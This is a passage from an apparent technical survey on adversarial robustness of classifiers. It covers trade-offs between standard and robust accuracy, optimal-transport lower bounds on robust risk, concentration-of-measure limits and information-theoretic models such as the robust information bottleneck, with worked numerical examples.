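Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues showed that no nonlinear classifier has a lower robust risk than the linear classifier above. They adapted an argument from *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020). Suppose the attacker always applies a fixed shift to each class, which moves the class means from ±μ to ±η. The Bayes classifier for means ±η has the lowest possible risk on the shifted data, so that risk is a lower bound on the robust risk of any classifier. The linear classifier above is that Bayes classifier. The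 worst attack on it moves every feature it uses by ε in the harmful direction, as the fixed shift does, so its robust risk equals the bound.

The same reasoning with a shift along μ gives a shorter proof of Theorem 4.1, though it finds only the most robust classifier, not the rest of the frontier.

Equal class sizes no longer guarantee that the trade-off disappears. The Bayes classifier weights each feature by μⱼ and the optimal robust classifier by ηⱼ, and these weights are proportional only if all the nonzero means have the same size. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider means of the same size unlikely in practice. They also proved, however, that for classes of equal size the loss of standard accuracy is at most proportional to ε² when the budget is small enough.

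An example from Hu and colleagues shows how much the trade-off depends on the size of the budget, and how its two causes combine. Four features have means of ±1 and 48 have means of ±0.5. If the classes are equally large, a budget of 0.25 lowers standard accuracy by about 0.001 percentage points. A budget of 0.75, well beyond the range of the ε² result, makes the optimal robust classifier drop all 48 weaker features, and its standard risk rises from almost zero to 2.3 per cent.

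If one class is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as the other, the Bayes classifier still mislabels less than 0.1 per cent of either class. With the budget of 0.75, however, the optimal robust classifier mislabels half of the smaller class, because its threshold lies exactly at that class's mean. Its robust risk is 11.7 per cent, only slightly below the 11.9 per cent from always predicting the larger class.

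### Sudden jumps with three classes

With three classes whose means lie on a line, a trade-off can arise against an ℓ2 attack even if the classes are equally large. For example, if the means are −2, 0 and 2, each class has variance 1 and the attack budget is 0.5, the Bayes classifier puts its thresholds at −1 and 1. It has a standard risk of 21.2 per cent and a robust risk of 41.1 per cent. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a higher standard risk, 34.9 per cent, but a lower robust risk, 37.8 per cent.

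In Theorem 5.1, Dobriban and colleagues find the most robust classifier among those that assign one interval to each class. Its middle interval is either absent or wider than 2ε. If the interval were narrower, an attacker could push every input out of it, so the classifier would misclassify the whole middle class under attack, and removing the interval would protect the outer classes better. A small change in class sizes can therefore take the middle interval from absent to wider than 2ε, with no widths in between.

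In the example, the Bayes classifier starts to predict the middle class when its share exceeds about 6 per cent, and the interval for that class grows from zero width. The optimal robust classifier does not predict the middle class until the share reaches about 38 per cent, when the interval appears with a width of 2.4. At that point two classifiers have the same robust risk of 42 per cent, but their standard risks are 39 and 22 per cent. Minimising robust risk alone would not favour the one with the lower standard risk. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples of such ties in tasks with two classes, and suggests that choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers could reduce the trade-off.

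Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other kind of classifier improves on these intervals. They prove this for the case where the middle class is rare enough. They also prove that the intervals are optimal among classifiers that either never predict the middle class or keep the regions of the outer classes more than 2ε apart. The two-class proof does not fully extend to three classes, because they find a nonlinear classifier that no choice of intervals can match on all three classes at once.

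### Classes with different noise

So far the two classes have had noise of the same shape. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, showed that a difference in shape can bring the Bayes boundary close to almost every input of a class. If both classes have the same small variance in all directions, the distance from nearly every input to the boundary is about half the distance between the means, in any number of dimensions. But if one class has almost no variance in some direction while the other varies in every direction, nearly all inputs of the first class lie very close to the boundary.

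A one-dimensional example shows why. Let both classes have mean 0 and equal size, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The Bayes classifier assigns an input to the narrow class if it lies within 0.03 of zero. It is right 98.7 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.05 can push every input of the narrow class out of that interval, so the robust risk is 53 per cent. Widening the interval to within 0.08 of zero lowers the robust risk to 5.3 per cent but raises the standard risk from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent. Robustness and accuracy can therefore conflict at the population level even when the classes are equally large, but a fragile Bayes classifier does not imply that every accurate classifier is fragile.

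Even noise that both classes share can have this effect if it differs between directions. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) describes two normally distributed classes for which the Bayes classifier has a very low standard risk but a robust risk of at least 1/2. A classifier that first projects the same inputs onto a suitable subspace stays robust.

To test their theory on data closer to photographs, Richardson and Weiss fitted mixtures of normal distributions to images of faces and handwritten digits and then drew new images from the fitted models. They knew the exact distribution of these images, so they could compute the Bayes classifier, which was nearly 100 per cent accurate. They made two versions of each of 15 tasks. In one, every component of the mixtures had the same small noise. In the other, they added one component with much larger noise to each class.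 For telling male from female faces, fooling the Bayes classifier in the first version took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. In the second version it took an average change of 0.9, which was almost invisible.

They also trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on the 15 tasks with equal noise. Every network was accurate but fragile, even though the Bayes classifier was both accurate and robust. For recognising smiles, fooling the network took an average change of 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes classifier. Training on up to a million images did not help noticeably. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, produced robust networks at only one of the settings they tried, and those networks were clearly less accurate than the Bayes classifier, a loss that a population trade-off cannot explain.

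A support vector machine that compares inputs by their distance did learn robust classifiers from the same images. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, it was again more robust than the networks, but its accuracy was 7 per cent lower on average. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real photographs, we can't tell from this result alone whether a better method would have avoided the loss.

### How much depends on the normal distribution

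The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses an isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, and the theorem's conclusion also depends on the distributions being normal. In Dobriban and colleagues' model, moving an input one unit towards the mean of class +1 multiplies the odds of that label by e^(2m). The attack in effect brings the means closer together, which reduces this factor to e^(2(m − ε)). An input must then lie further from the midpoint between the means for its position to outweigh the larger size of the other class, so the threshold moves.

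The threshold need not move when the noise has a different shape. Suppose each class has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|z − mean|). Between the two means, moving one unit multiplies the odds by e², however far apart the means are, so bringing them closer does not move the threshold. With m = 1 and π = 0.2, the Bayes threshold is 0.69, as in the normal case, and by the fixed-shift argument the Bayes classifier is also the optimal robust classifier for every budget below 0.31. For normal noise, a budget of 0.3 already moves the threshold to 0.99. Unequal class sizes alone therefore do not produce a trade-off. Beyond a budget of 0.31, the optimal robust classifier in the Laplace case switches to always predicting the larger class.

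Hu and colleagues also found that class sizes play a fundamentally different role for a family of heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Standard accuracy still fell when the classes were the same size.

The effect of unequal noise extends more easily beyond normal distributions. Richardson and Weiss proved a version for features that take a limited number of values. If one class almost always has the same value of some feature, while every combination of feature values has some probability in the other, then changing that feature by a single step moves almost any input from the first class across the Bayes boundary.

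The two-class result on unequal sizes explains little of the accuracy loss on image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, yet adversarial training lowers standard accuracy there by several percentage points. The three-class example and the examples with unequal noise do not require unequal class sizes, so the causes they describe could still contribute to the loss there.

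## Overlap between classes under attack: limits for every classifier

An attack on two normally distributed classes has the same effect as moving their means closer together. Similarly, an attacker who can move inputs makes any two classes overlap more, and no classifier can be right about both where they overlap. The overlap therefore sets a minimum robust risk for every classifier, including the largest neural network. The most accurate classifier may itself reach this minimum, so the limit does not imply that robustness requires giving up accuracy.

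### Sensitivity of the most accurate boundary

Statisticians call the task of deciding which of two distributions produced an observation hypothesis testing. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, used it to study an attacker who changes the distributions themselves instead of moving each input within a budget. The input is one number, and each class has a known density with parameters such as its mean and standard deviation. A classifier is a list of boundary points on the line, and its output switches at each of them. Its sensitivity is

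S = the largest absolute value among the derivatives of its accuracy with respect to the parameters

With a sensitivity of 0.03, changing the most harmful parameter by 0.1 changes accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

In their example, the two classes are equally large, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 9, the other with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The most accurate classifier assigns inputs between 3.65 and 18.78 to the narrower class and is right 78.9 per cent of the time. Its sensitivity is 0.033, and the parameter that matters most is the standard deviation of the narrower class. Widening the interval to 1.83–20.60 lowers the sensitivity to 0.020 and the accuracy to 77.7 per cent. If an attacker then moves the means to 1 and 7 and raises the standard deviations to 11 and 5.5, the classifier with the wider interval is 69.4 per cent accurate and the original one 68.0 per cent.

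Theorem 3.1 of Al Makdah and colleagues shows why a classifier can usually trade some accuracy for lower sensitivity. Moving the boundary a small amount t from its most accurate position changes accuracy only in proportion to t². Sensitivity generally changes in proportion to t, provided that a change in the most harmful parameter would shift the best boundary. A small move in the right direction therefore lowers sensitivity while barely reducing accuracy. The theorem also assumes that one derivative is strictly the largest. When two tie, reducing one may increase the other, and the result can fail.

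Adding a boundary can raise both accuracy and sensitivity. In the same example, a classifier with the single boundary 3.65 is 78.3 per cent accurate and has a sensitivity of 0.027. Adding the second boundary raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and sensitivity by about a fifth. Al Makdah and colleagues suggest that this explains why linear classifiers sometimes withstand attacks better than neural networks. But when they placed two boundaries to minimise sensitivity at each level of accuracy, the resulting classifiers were less sensitive than linear classifiers with the same accuracy.

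Low sensitivity does not guarantee low robust risk. A classifier that always gives the same output has zero sensitivity, because its accuracy does not depend on the shape of either class, but it misclassifies half the inputs when the classes are equally large. If robustness is measured by sensitivity, almost every task has a trade-off, even tasks where one classifier minimises both standard and robust risk.

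### Pairing inputs that an attacker can merge

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) give the exact limit on robust risk itself for two equally large classes. As with the alternating labels, if two inputs from opposite classes lie at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the classifier then errs on at least one.

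Now pair all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other, so that every input has a partner with the opposite label. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling, and the search for the cheapest one optimal transport. Here a pair costs 1 if its members lie more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise. Let D_ε be the lowest achievable average cost, which is the smallest share of probability that must be paired at a distance over 2ε. On the remaining share, 1 − D_ε, every classifier makes at least one error per pair under attack. Since each pair contains two inputs,

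R_rob(f, ε) ≥ ½(1 − D_ε) for every classifier f

Some classifier always attains this bound. This is easiest to see for a finite set with n examples in each class. A line joins two examples with opposite labels if they lie at most 2ε apart, and M is the largest number of lines that can be chosen so that no two share an example. By Kőnig's theorem for bipartite graphs, deleting some M examples removes every line. Any two remaining examples with opposite labels then lie more than 2ε apart. A classifier that outputs +1 within ε of each remaining example labelled +1, and −1 everywhere else, therefore classifies every remaining example correctly under any attack within the budget. It errs on at most M of the 2n examples. The best pairing of examples across the two classes leaves n − M pairs more than 2ε apart, so D_ε = 1 − M/n, and M/(2n) equals the bound ½(1 − D_ε).

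For continuous distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues proved the same result using Kantorovich duality, a general theorem about transport costs. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof. When ε = 0, only identical inputs can form a free pair, so the formula gives the risk of the Bayes classifier.

The argument assumes that the classifier must choose a label. If it could decline to label the halfway point, it would avoid mislabelling either input. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, analyse that option for a different attacker, who replaces a share of the observations in a sample.

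### A limit that rises without a trade-off

As a check, consider two equally large normal classes with means ±μ, where ‖μ‖ = 1, and variance 1 in every direction, and let ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Along the line through the means, the classes are centred at −1 and 1. Shifting every input of the lower class up by 2ε = 1 moves its centre to 0. Its bell curve then shares an area of 2Q(0.5), or 61.7 per cent, with that of the upper class, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. This means that 61.7 per cent of each class can be paired with inputs of the other class exactly 2ε away, so D_ε is at most 38.3 per cent and no classifier has a robust risk below 30.9 per cent.

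The classifier with its boundary at the midpoint has a robust risk of Q(1 − 0.5), which is also 30.9 per cent, so the pairing was the best possible. This classifier is the Bayes classifier, with a standard risk of Q(1), or 15.9 per cent. The attack nearly doubles the lowest achievable risk, but there is no population trade-off, because one classifier minimises both risks. The midpoint classifier continues to minimise both as ε grows from 0 to 1 and the limit rises from 15.9 to 50 per cent. A trade-off appears only beyond ε = 1. The attacker can then merge the two classes completely, and a constant classifier, with a robust risk of 50 per cent, does better under attack than the midpoint classifier.

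For equally large classes, a population trade-off exists exactly when every Bayes classifier has a robust risk above ½(1 − D_ε). The height of the limit does not determine whether that happens, as the following tasks show:

| Task | Lowest robust risk | Robust risk of the Bayes classifier | Standard accuracy lost by the most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classes, ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | none |
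| Four alternating pieces of width 0.25, ε = 0.05 | 30% | 30% | none |
| Alternating pieces of width ε | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Normal classes with mean 0 and standard deviations 0.01 and 1, ε = 0.05 | 5.3% | 53% | 1.9 points |

The last task has by far the lowest limit and still has a trade-off. Pydi and Jog's Theorem 7 covers this task, in which two normal classes have the same mean and different spreads. They constructed an optimal pairing and showed that the best classifier assigns a single interval around the mean to the narrower class. The interval that reaches within 0.08 of zero is therefore the most robust of all classifiers, not just of intervals.

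Bhagoji and colleagues also identified what determines whether a trade-off arises when both classes are normal with the same covariance. The best attack shifts one class by z and the other by −z, where z is the shift within the attacker's budget that makes the remaining difference between the means as small as possible relative to the noise. If the budget has the same shape as the noise, so that shifts that use equal amounts of the budget are also equally likely as noise, the best z points along μ. The boundary then stays where it was, whatever the size of the budget, and only the limit rises. If the shapes differ, the best z generally points in another direction and the boundary turns with it, which creates a trade-off. This happens when an ℓ∞ attacker faces features with means of different sizes, or an ℓ2 attacker faces features with different variances.

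### Limits computed for image datasets

The finite version of the formula needs no assumption about the shape of the classes, so Bhagoji and colleagues could apply it to images. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They computed the distance between every two images of opposite classes, marked the pairs that an ℓ2 attacker could merge, and found the best matching. They compared the resulting limit with the error rate of adversarially trained networks on the same images.

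The networks fell short of the limit, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10, although its classes were the hardest for an attacker to merge. Pydi and Jog report a limit of zero for classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, twice the budget beyond which training failed for classes 3 and 7. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the limit stays at zero for budgets up to 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale, five times the budget Mądry and colleagues used to train their network.

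A limit of zero means that some classifier labels all of these images correctly under every allowed attack, so overlap cannot explain why networks err on them. The limit may still be above zero across all photographs of this kind. For any fixed classifier, the error rate on a random sample equals the true risk on average, but choosing the best classifier for that sample can only lower the rate. Limits computed from samples are therefore too low on average, and a larger sample may contain closer pairs of images from different classes.

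Pydi and Jog tried to approximate the underlying distribution more closely by placing a normal distribution around each image. With a standard deviation equal to half the average distance between images of opposite classes, they found that every classifier must err on at least 25 per cent of CIFAR-10 inputs at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The added noise accounts for much of this figure. Two images at the average distance, each surrounded by this much noise, overlap as heavily as the normal classes with ‖μ‖ = 1, for which the best standard risk is already 15.9 per cent. The bound applies to images with that noise, which some training methods add deliberately, but we can infer little from it about clean photographs.

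### More than two classes

With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of images an attacker can merge is not enough to determine the lowest robust risk. Suppose there are three images, each from a different class, and an attacker can move any two of them to the same point. If the attacker can also move all three to one point, the classifier can be right about only one image there, and the lowest robust risk is 2/3. If not, a classifier that chooses its label at random can do better. At each point where two images can meet, it picks one of the two possible labels with equal probability, so it is right about each image half the time. A classifier with fixed outputs would still be right about only one of the three.

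Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, record which groups of examples an attacker can turn into the same input, not just which pairs. For each group, the probabilities that the classifier is right about each member under attack can sum to at most 1. The lowest robust risk can then be found with a linear program that maximises the average of these probabilities under these constraints.

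Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the multiclass limits to this loss and others. The program keeps the same constraints but maximises the average logarithm of the probabilities. If an attacker can merge three equally large classes completely, the lowest error rate is 2/3 and the lowest cross-entropy loss is log 3, about 1.10. An error-rate limit is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss, but a looser one.

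They tested the method on 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Because the number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes, they compared a calculation that allowed groups of up to three classes with one that allowed only pairs. Larger groups gave tighter limits, but the difference was slight at small budgets. The pairs-only calculation, which needs less computation, is therefore useful for the budgets of most interest, though 200 images are too few to support strong conclusions about handwriting in general.

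The exact limit can also be unstable. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe three classes that an attacker can only just move to a common point. If one class shifts by an arbitrarily small amount, the attacker can no longer make it meet the other two, and the lowest robust risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Estimates from samples can therefore be far off when many examples lie almost exactly at the edge of the attacker's budget.

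### Small error regions in high dimensions

Other results concern how far inputs lie from the errors of an imperfect classifier. They rely on concentration of measure: in some high-dimensional distributions, any region that holds more than a tiny share of the probability lies near almost everything else. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this to points on high-dimensional spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) and *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) derive bounds for wider families of distributions. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples are inevitable in certain high-dimensional settings.

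The normal distribution allows an exact statement. Suppose the inputs of one class have d independent coordinates with variance 1, and a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the attacker gains least if the region of errors is a half-space, and a half-space with a probability of 1 per cent begins 2.33 from the mean. An ℓ2 attacker can therefore make the classifier err on at least a share Q(2.33 − ε) of the class. For a classifier that mislabels only 0.01 per cent, 3.72 replaces 2.33:

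| Budget ε | Minimum error under attack, standard error 1% | Minimum error under attack, standard error 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 37% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 24% |
| 4 | 95% | 61% |

None of these numbers depends on d, but the typical length of an input is about √d, so it grows with d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55. A change of length 2.33, or about 4 per cent of that, is enough to move half of the inputs to points that the classifier gets wrong. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 raises the required change to only about 7 per cent.

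This bound does not imply a trade-off either, because it falls as standard error falls and so allows a more accurate classifier to be more robust. If the classifier never errs, the bound disappears, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, whereas the transport limit can still be positive. High dimension alone also does not force classifiers to be fragile. For example, if two normal classes in 3,072 dimensions each have a mean at a distance of 10 from their midpoint, the midpoint classifier has a robust risk of less than one in a million at ε = 5.

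The choice of norm also matters. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 coordinates, but the error region may be a half-space that depends on only one. Reaching it from half the inputs then takes a change of 2.33 in that coordinate, which is large relative to the pixel's usual variation.

It is doubtful that photographs concentrate in this way. The calculation assumes that images of a class vary independently in all 3,072 coordinates, but neighbouring pixels are strongly related. If the images varied in only 20 independent directions, their typical distance from the class average would be about 4.5. The theorem would still hold, but a change of 2.33 would be about half of that distance and no longer small. Images may also form separate clusters, for instance by viewpoint or background. A classifier could then make all its errors within one rare cluster, far from the other images, and an attacker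 would gain little from those errors until the budget was large enough to move other images into that cluster.

Knowing more about each class would give sharper limits. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines optimal transport, which bounds the risk of the best classifier, with the high-dimensional geometry of each class, which makes the bound explicit. But that geometry is unknown for photographs.

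## Models based on mutual information and Fisher information

A neural network computes features of its input and uses them to assign a label. Several researchers have asked how much information a feature can contain about the label while staying insensitive to small changes in the input. Their models measure information instead of error rates, so deriving a limit on accuracy from a limit on information takes a further step.

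### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

The entropy H(Y) of a label is the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the input. It is 1 bit for two equally common classes and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for ten. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from learning a feature T:

I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

It is zero if T and Y are independent and equals H(Y) if T determines the label.

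The information bottleneck is a method for choosing T, which may be a noisy function of the input X. It keeps information about the label and discards the rest by minimising

−I(T; Y) + γ · I(T; X)

where a larger γ means more compression. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the solution when X is a single bit that usually equals a binary label. The best T is X flipped with some probability. If X equals the label 90 per cent of the time, an unflipped T carries 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about the label. Flipping it 10 per cent of the time lowers these to 0.53 and 0.32 bits.

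Fano's inequality turns such numbers into error rates. Suppose a classifier guesses one of K classes from T and errs with probability e. Someone who knows the guess still has to learn whether it is wrong and, if so, which of the other K − 1 classes is right. Therefore

H(Y | T) ≤ h₂(e) + e · log₂(K − 1), where h₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For two equally common classes, this becomes h₂(e) ≥ 1 − I(Y; T). The error rate is therefore at least 1.3 per cent when the feature carries 0.9 bits of information about the label, and at least 11 per cent when it carries 0.5 bits.

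The ordinary information bottleneck does not account for an attacker's budget. Dividing one input coordinate by 1,000 loses no information, so the method still chooses an equivalent feature, even though an attacker with the same ε can now change that coordinate completely.

### A penalty on sensitivity

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, added a term that does depend on the scale of the input. Their robust information bottleneck minimises

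−I(T; Y) + γ · I(T; X) + β · Φ(T | X)

Here Φ(T | X) is the Fisher information of the feature, the average of ‖∇ₓ log p(t | x)‖² over inputs x and feature values t. The density of T given the input x is p(t | x), and the gradient measures how sharply this density changes with x. In a second version, Pensia and colleagues replace both information terms with mmse(Y | T), the smallest average squared error possible when predicting the label from T.

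For a linear feature T = w·X + ξ with standard normal noise ξ, log p(t | x) is −(t − w·x)²/2 up to a constant, so its gradient with respect to x is (t − w·x)w, or ξw. Since ξ² averages 1, the Fisher information Φ is ‖w‖², and penalising it is the same as penalising large weights. Shrinking T after adding the noise does not reduce the penalty, because rescaling T leaves Φ unchanged.

A low Φ also forces compression. If X has d coordinates, Pensia and colleagues' Lemma 2 states

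I(X; T) ≤ h(X) − (d/2) · log₂[ 2πe·d / (Φ(T | X) + J(X)) ]

where h(X) and J(X) are the entropy and the Fisher information of the input distribution, neither of which depends on T. For independent standard normal coordinates, the right-hand side simplifies to (d/2) · log₂(1 + Φ/d). With Φ = 1 it is at most 0.72 bits in any number of dimensions. By Fano's inequality, any classifier that reads such a feature errs at least 4.8 per cent of the time on two equally common classes.

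This bound no longer limits accuracy once Φ is a little larger. When Φ reaches 3 in one dimension, or about 1.4 in many dimensions, the bound allows a full bit, which is enough to determine a binary label. Most of the information in an image is irrelevant to its label, so a feature can lose nearly all of that information and still classify perfectly.

Pensia and colleagues also motivate the penalty with the Cramér–Rao inequality, which implies that a feature with low Fisher information gives only a poor estimate of the input X. The inequality concerns estimating the input, which is much harder than predicting its label.

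### Inputs and labels that are jointly Gaussian

Pensia and colleagues solved their objective exactly for some cases in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian, with Y a list of numbers instead of a class. The best feature is then a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise. Suppose the coordinates of X are independent with variance 1. In the squared-error version, the solution pairs directions in X with directions in Y. If λ is the squared covariance of a pair, then

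squared weight on the direction = √(λ/β) − 1 if λ > β, and 0 otherwise

When the pairs have covariances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and β is 0.09, the squared weights are 2, 0.67 and 0. As β grows, the weights on weaker directions fall to zero first, and eventually all the weights are zero.

If Y is a single number, however, there is only one direction to keep, and β changes only the length of w. A classifier that outputs the sign of w·x then has the same boundary, and so the same standard and robust accuracy, for every β below the cut-off. The feature T still loses information about Y as β grows. The two terms of the objective therefore conflict even though the classifier has no trade-off between standard and robust accuracy, so a curve obtained by varying β does not prove that a population trade-off exists.

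### Two features with unequal noise

The boundary does rotate in a two-feature example from Pensia and colleagues. The classes are equally common, with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each class the first feature has variance 2 and the second 0.2. The objective is mmse(Y | T) + β‖w‖², where Y is the class mean, so the squared error counts both coordinates.

The noise ξ, which has variance 1, affects T exactly as an extra variance of 1/‖w‖² in every input feature would. The best weight on a feature is therefore proportional to

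mean / (variance + 1/‖w‖²)

With β = 0.01, the best w has length 3.2, so the extra variance is only 0.1 and the quieter second feature gets seven times the weight of the first. With β = 0.44, the length falls to 1, the extra variance rises to 1, and the ratio of the weights drops to 2.5. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, without the noise, against an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 1:

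| β | w | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.45, 3.15) | 99.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.44 | (0.37, 0.93) | 97.4% | 67.3% |

This trade-off exists at the population level, but it comes from the unequal variances. Kumano's optimal robust classifier for an ℓ2 attacker also adds the same constant to every variance. At ε = 1 the best constant is about 1.65, which gives 67.6 per cent robust and 96.3 per cent standard accuracy. Raising β moves the bottleneck's solution through the same family of classifiers, so here the penalty selects a point on an existing frontier.

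Keeping the noise in T lowers standard accuracy. A classifier that uses the noisy T has a standard accuracy of 97.5 per cent at β = 0.01 and 86.0 per cent at β = 0.44. When β is 4 or more, the best w is zero and T is pure noise.

On MNIST, Pensia and colleagues trained networks with the penalty and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel in a single step, here by 0.1. Without the penalty, a one-layer network classified 14.3 per cent of attacked images correctly and a deeper one 2.6 per cent. Raising β lowered standard accuracy in both. Accuracy under attack rose in the one-layer network but rose and then fell in the deeper one. Accuracy was lower under projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, but followed the same trend. They report that stronger attacks could defeat the classifier. The penalty helped against weak attacks, but these results do not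 show that it gives high robust accuracy.

### Average sensitivity and worst-case information

Fisher information describes the response to extremely small changes, averaged over the inputs. Pensia and colleagues prove that a perturbation of small length ε changes the distribution of T by at most about ε²Φ/2 at each input, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between distributions. Their Lemma 7 states an equality, but its proof gives only this upper bound. The approximation can fail at the perturbation sizes that matter.

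Suppose every input is either −0.1 or 0.1, and T is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − b))), a smooth switch at b with steepness k. For such a feature,

Φ(T | x) = k² · Pr(T = +1 | x) · Pr(T = −1 | x)

With k = 10,000 and b = 0.09, the average of Φ over the inputs is below 10⁻³⁵, yet lowering an input of 0.1 by slightly more than 0.01 reverses its output. With a switch at the midpoint, no change smaller than 0.1 reverses the output, but the penalty is also practically zero, so the objective barely distinguishes the two switches. When the classes are normally distributed, the objective can instead heavily penalize a robust classifier. Some inputs lie at any threshold, so a perfectly sharp threshold has infinite Fisher information, even when it defines the optimal robust classifier.

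Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, criticise Fisher information for capturing only average sensitivity. They define the vulnerability of a representation g, a function that computes features from the input, as

RV_ε(g) = the maximum of I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) over all X′ obtained by moving each input by at most ε

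What remains after the worst such change is the worst-case mutual information. Applying Fano's inequality to K equally common classes, they show that every classifier built on g satisfies

R_rob ≥ 1 − (worst-case mutual information + 1) / log₂ K

with information in bits. If an attacker can reduce the information to 1 bit in a ten-class task, for example, the robust risk is at least 40 per cent. For two classes this simplified bound is never positive, and the form with h₂ is needed.

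Even that form can be very loose, because the definition measures information about the input, not the label. If the representation is the classifier from the table with β = 0.44, its output carries 1 bit of information about the input. An attacker can reduce this only by making one output more common than the other, and the most uneven split within the budget, about 66 to 34, still leaves 0.92 bits. Fano's inequality then guarantees only that the robust risk is at least about 1 per cent, when it is actually 32.7 per cent. High worst-case information is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a representation that records only the background of a photograph could also have it.

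Zhu and colleagues report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, less vulnerable representations were associated with more robust classifiers. The theorem does not require standard accuracy to fall as robust accuracy rises. When classes are separated, a representation that outputs the correct label everywhere within the budget has zero vulnerability.

### Attacks that remove information about the label

Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, model an attacker who chooses a perturbation E to minimise I(U; X + E), the information that the perturbed input carries about U, the label or quantity to predict. This objective does not depend on a particular classifier, so a successful attack harms every possible one. When U is a class, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate. As with the optimal-transport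 limits, a high minimum does not by itself imply a trade-off.

The budget caps the average of ‖E‖² at D, so the attacker may change some inputs a lot and others hardly at all. The resulting limits therefore do not transfer directly to the usual attacker, who may move each input by at most ε.

In one of their models, the input consists of exact copies of a standard normal variable U. With one copy and D = 0.5, the best attack cancels half of the signal and adds noise, which leaves 0.5 bits of information about U. Independent noise with the same average squared size would leave 0.79 bits. With n copies, the best attack leaves ½ · log₂(n/D) bits, for D up to n. If there are 100 copies, an attack with D = 0.5 therefore leaves 3.8 bits, and the attacker needs D = 50 to reduce this to 0.5 bits.

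Redundancy helps here because the attacker's total budget stays fixed as the number of copies grows. If the attacker can instead change every copy by a fixed amount, the total budget grows in proportion to n and the extra copies give no protection. The many weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues fail against an ℓ∞ attacker for a similar reason.

### Whether compression makes decisions fragile

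Yi and colleagues take the benefit of redundancy as support for an earlier argument by Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. In that argument, a classifier reduces an input of N numbers to M numbers, with M much smaller than N, and uses only those M numbers to choose a label. Xie and colleagues assume that valid inputs with different labels lie at least a fixed distance apart, so a perfect classifier exists. They argue that compression still makes a classifier much more sensitive to attacks than to random noise.

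Their Theorem 2 compares the largest change that a tiny perturbation can cause in the M outputs with the average change caused by a random perturbation of the same length. For an input with N dimensions, the ratio is at least √(N/M), because M outputs can respond to at most M independent directions of the input. An attacker puts the whole perturbation into the most sensitive of these directions, while a random perturbation spreads over all N. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten output scores, the ratio is at least about 8.9.

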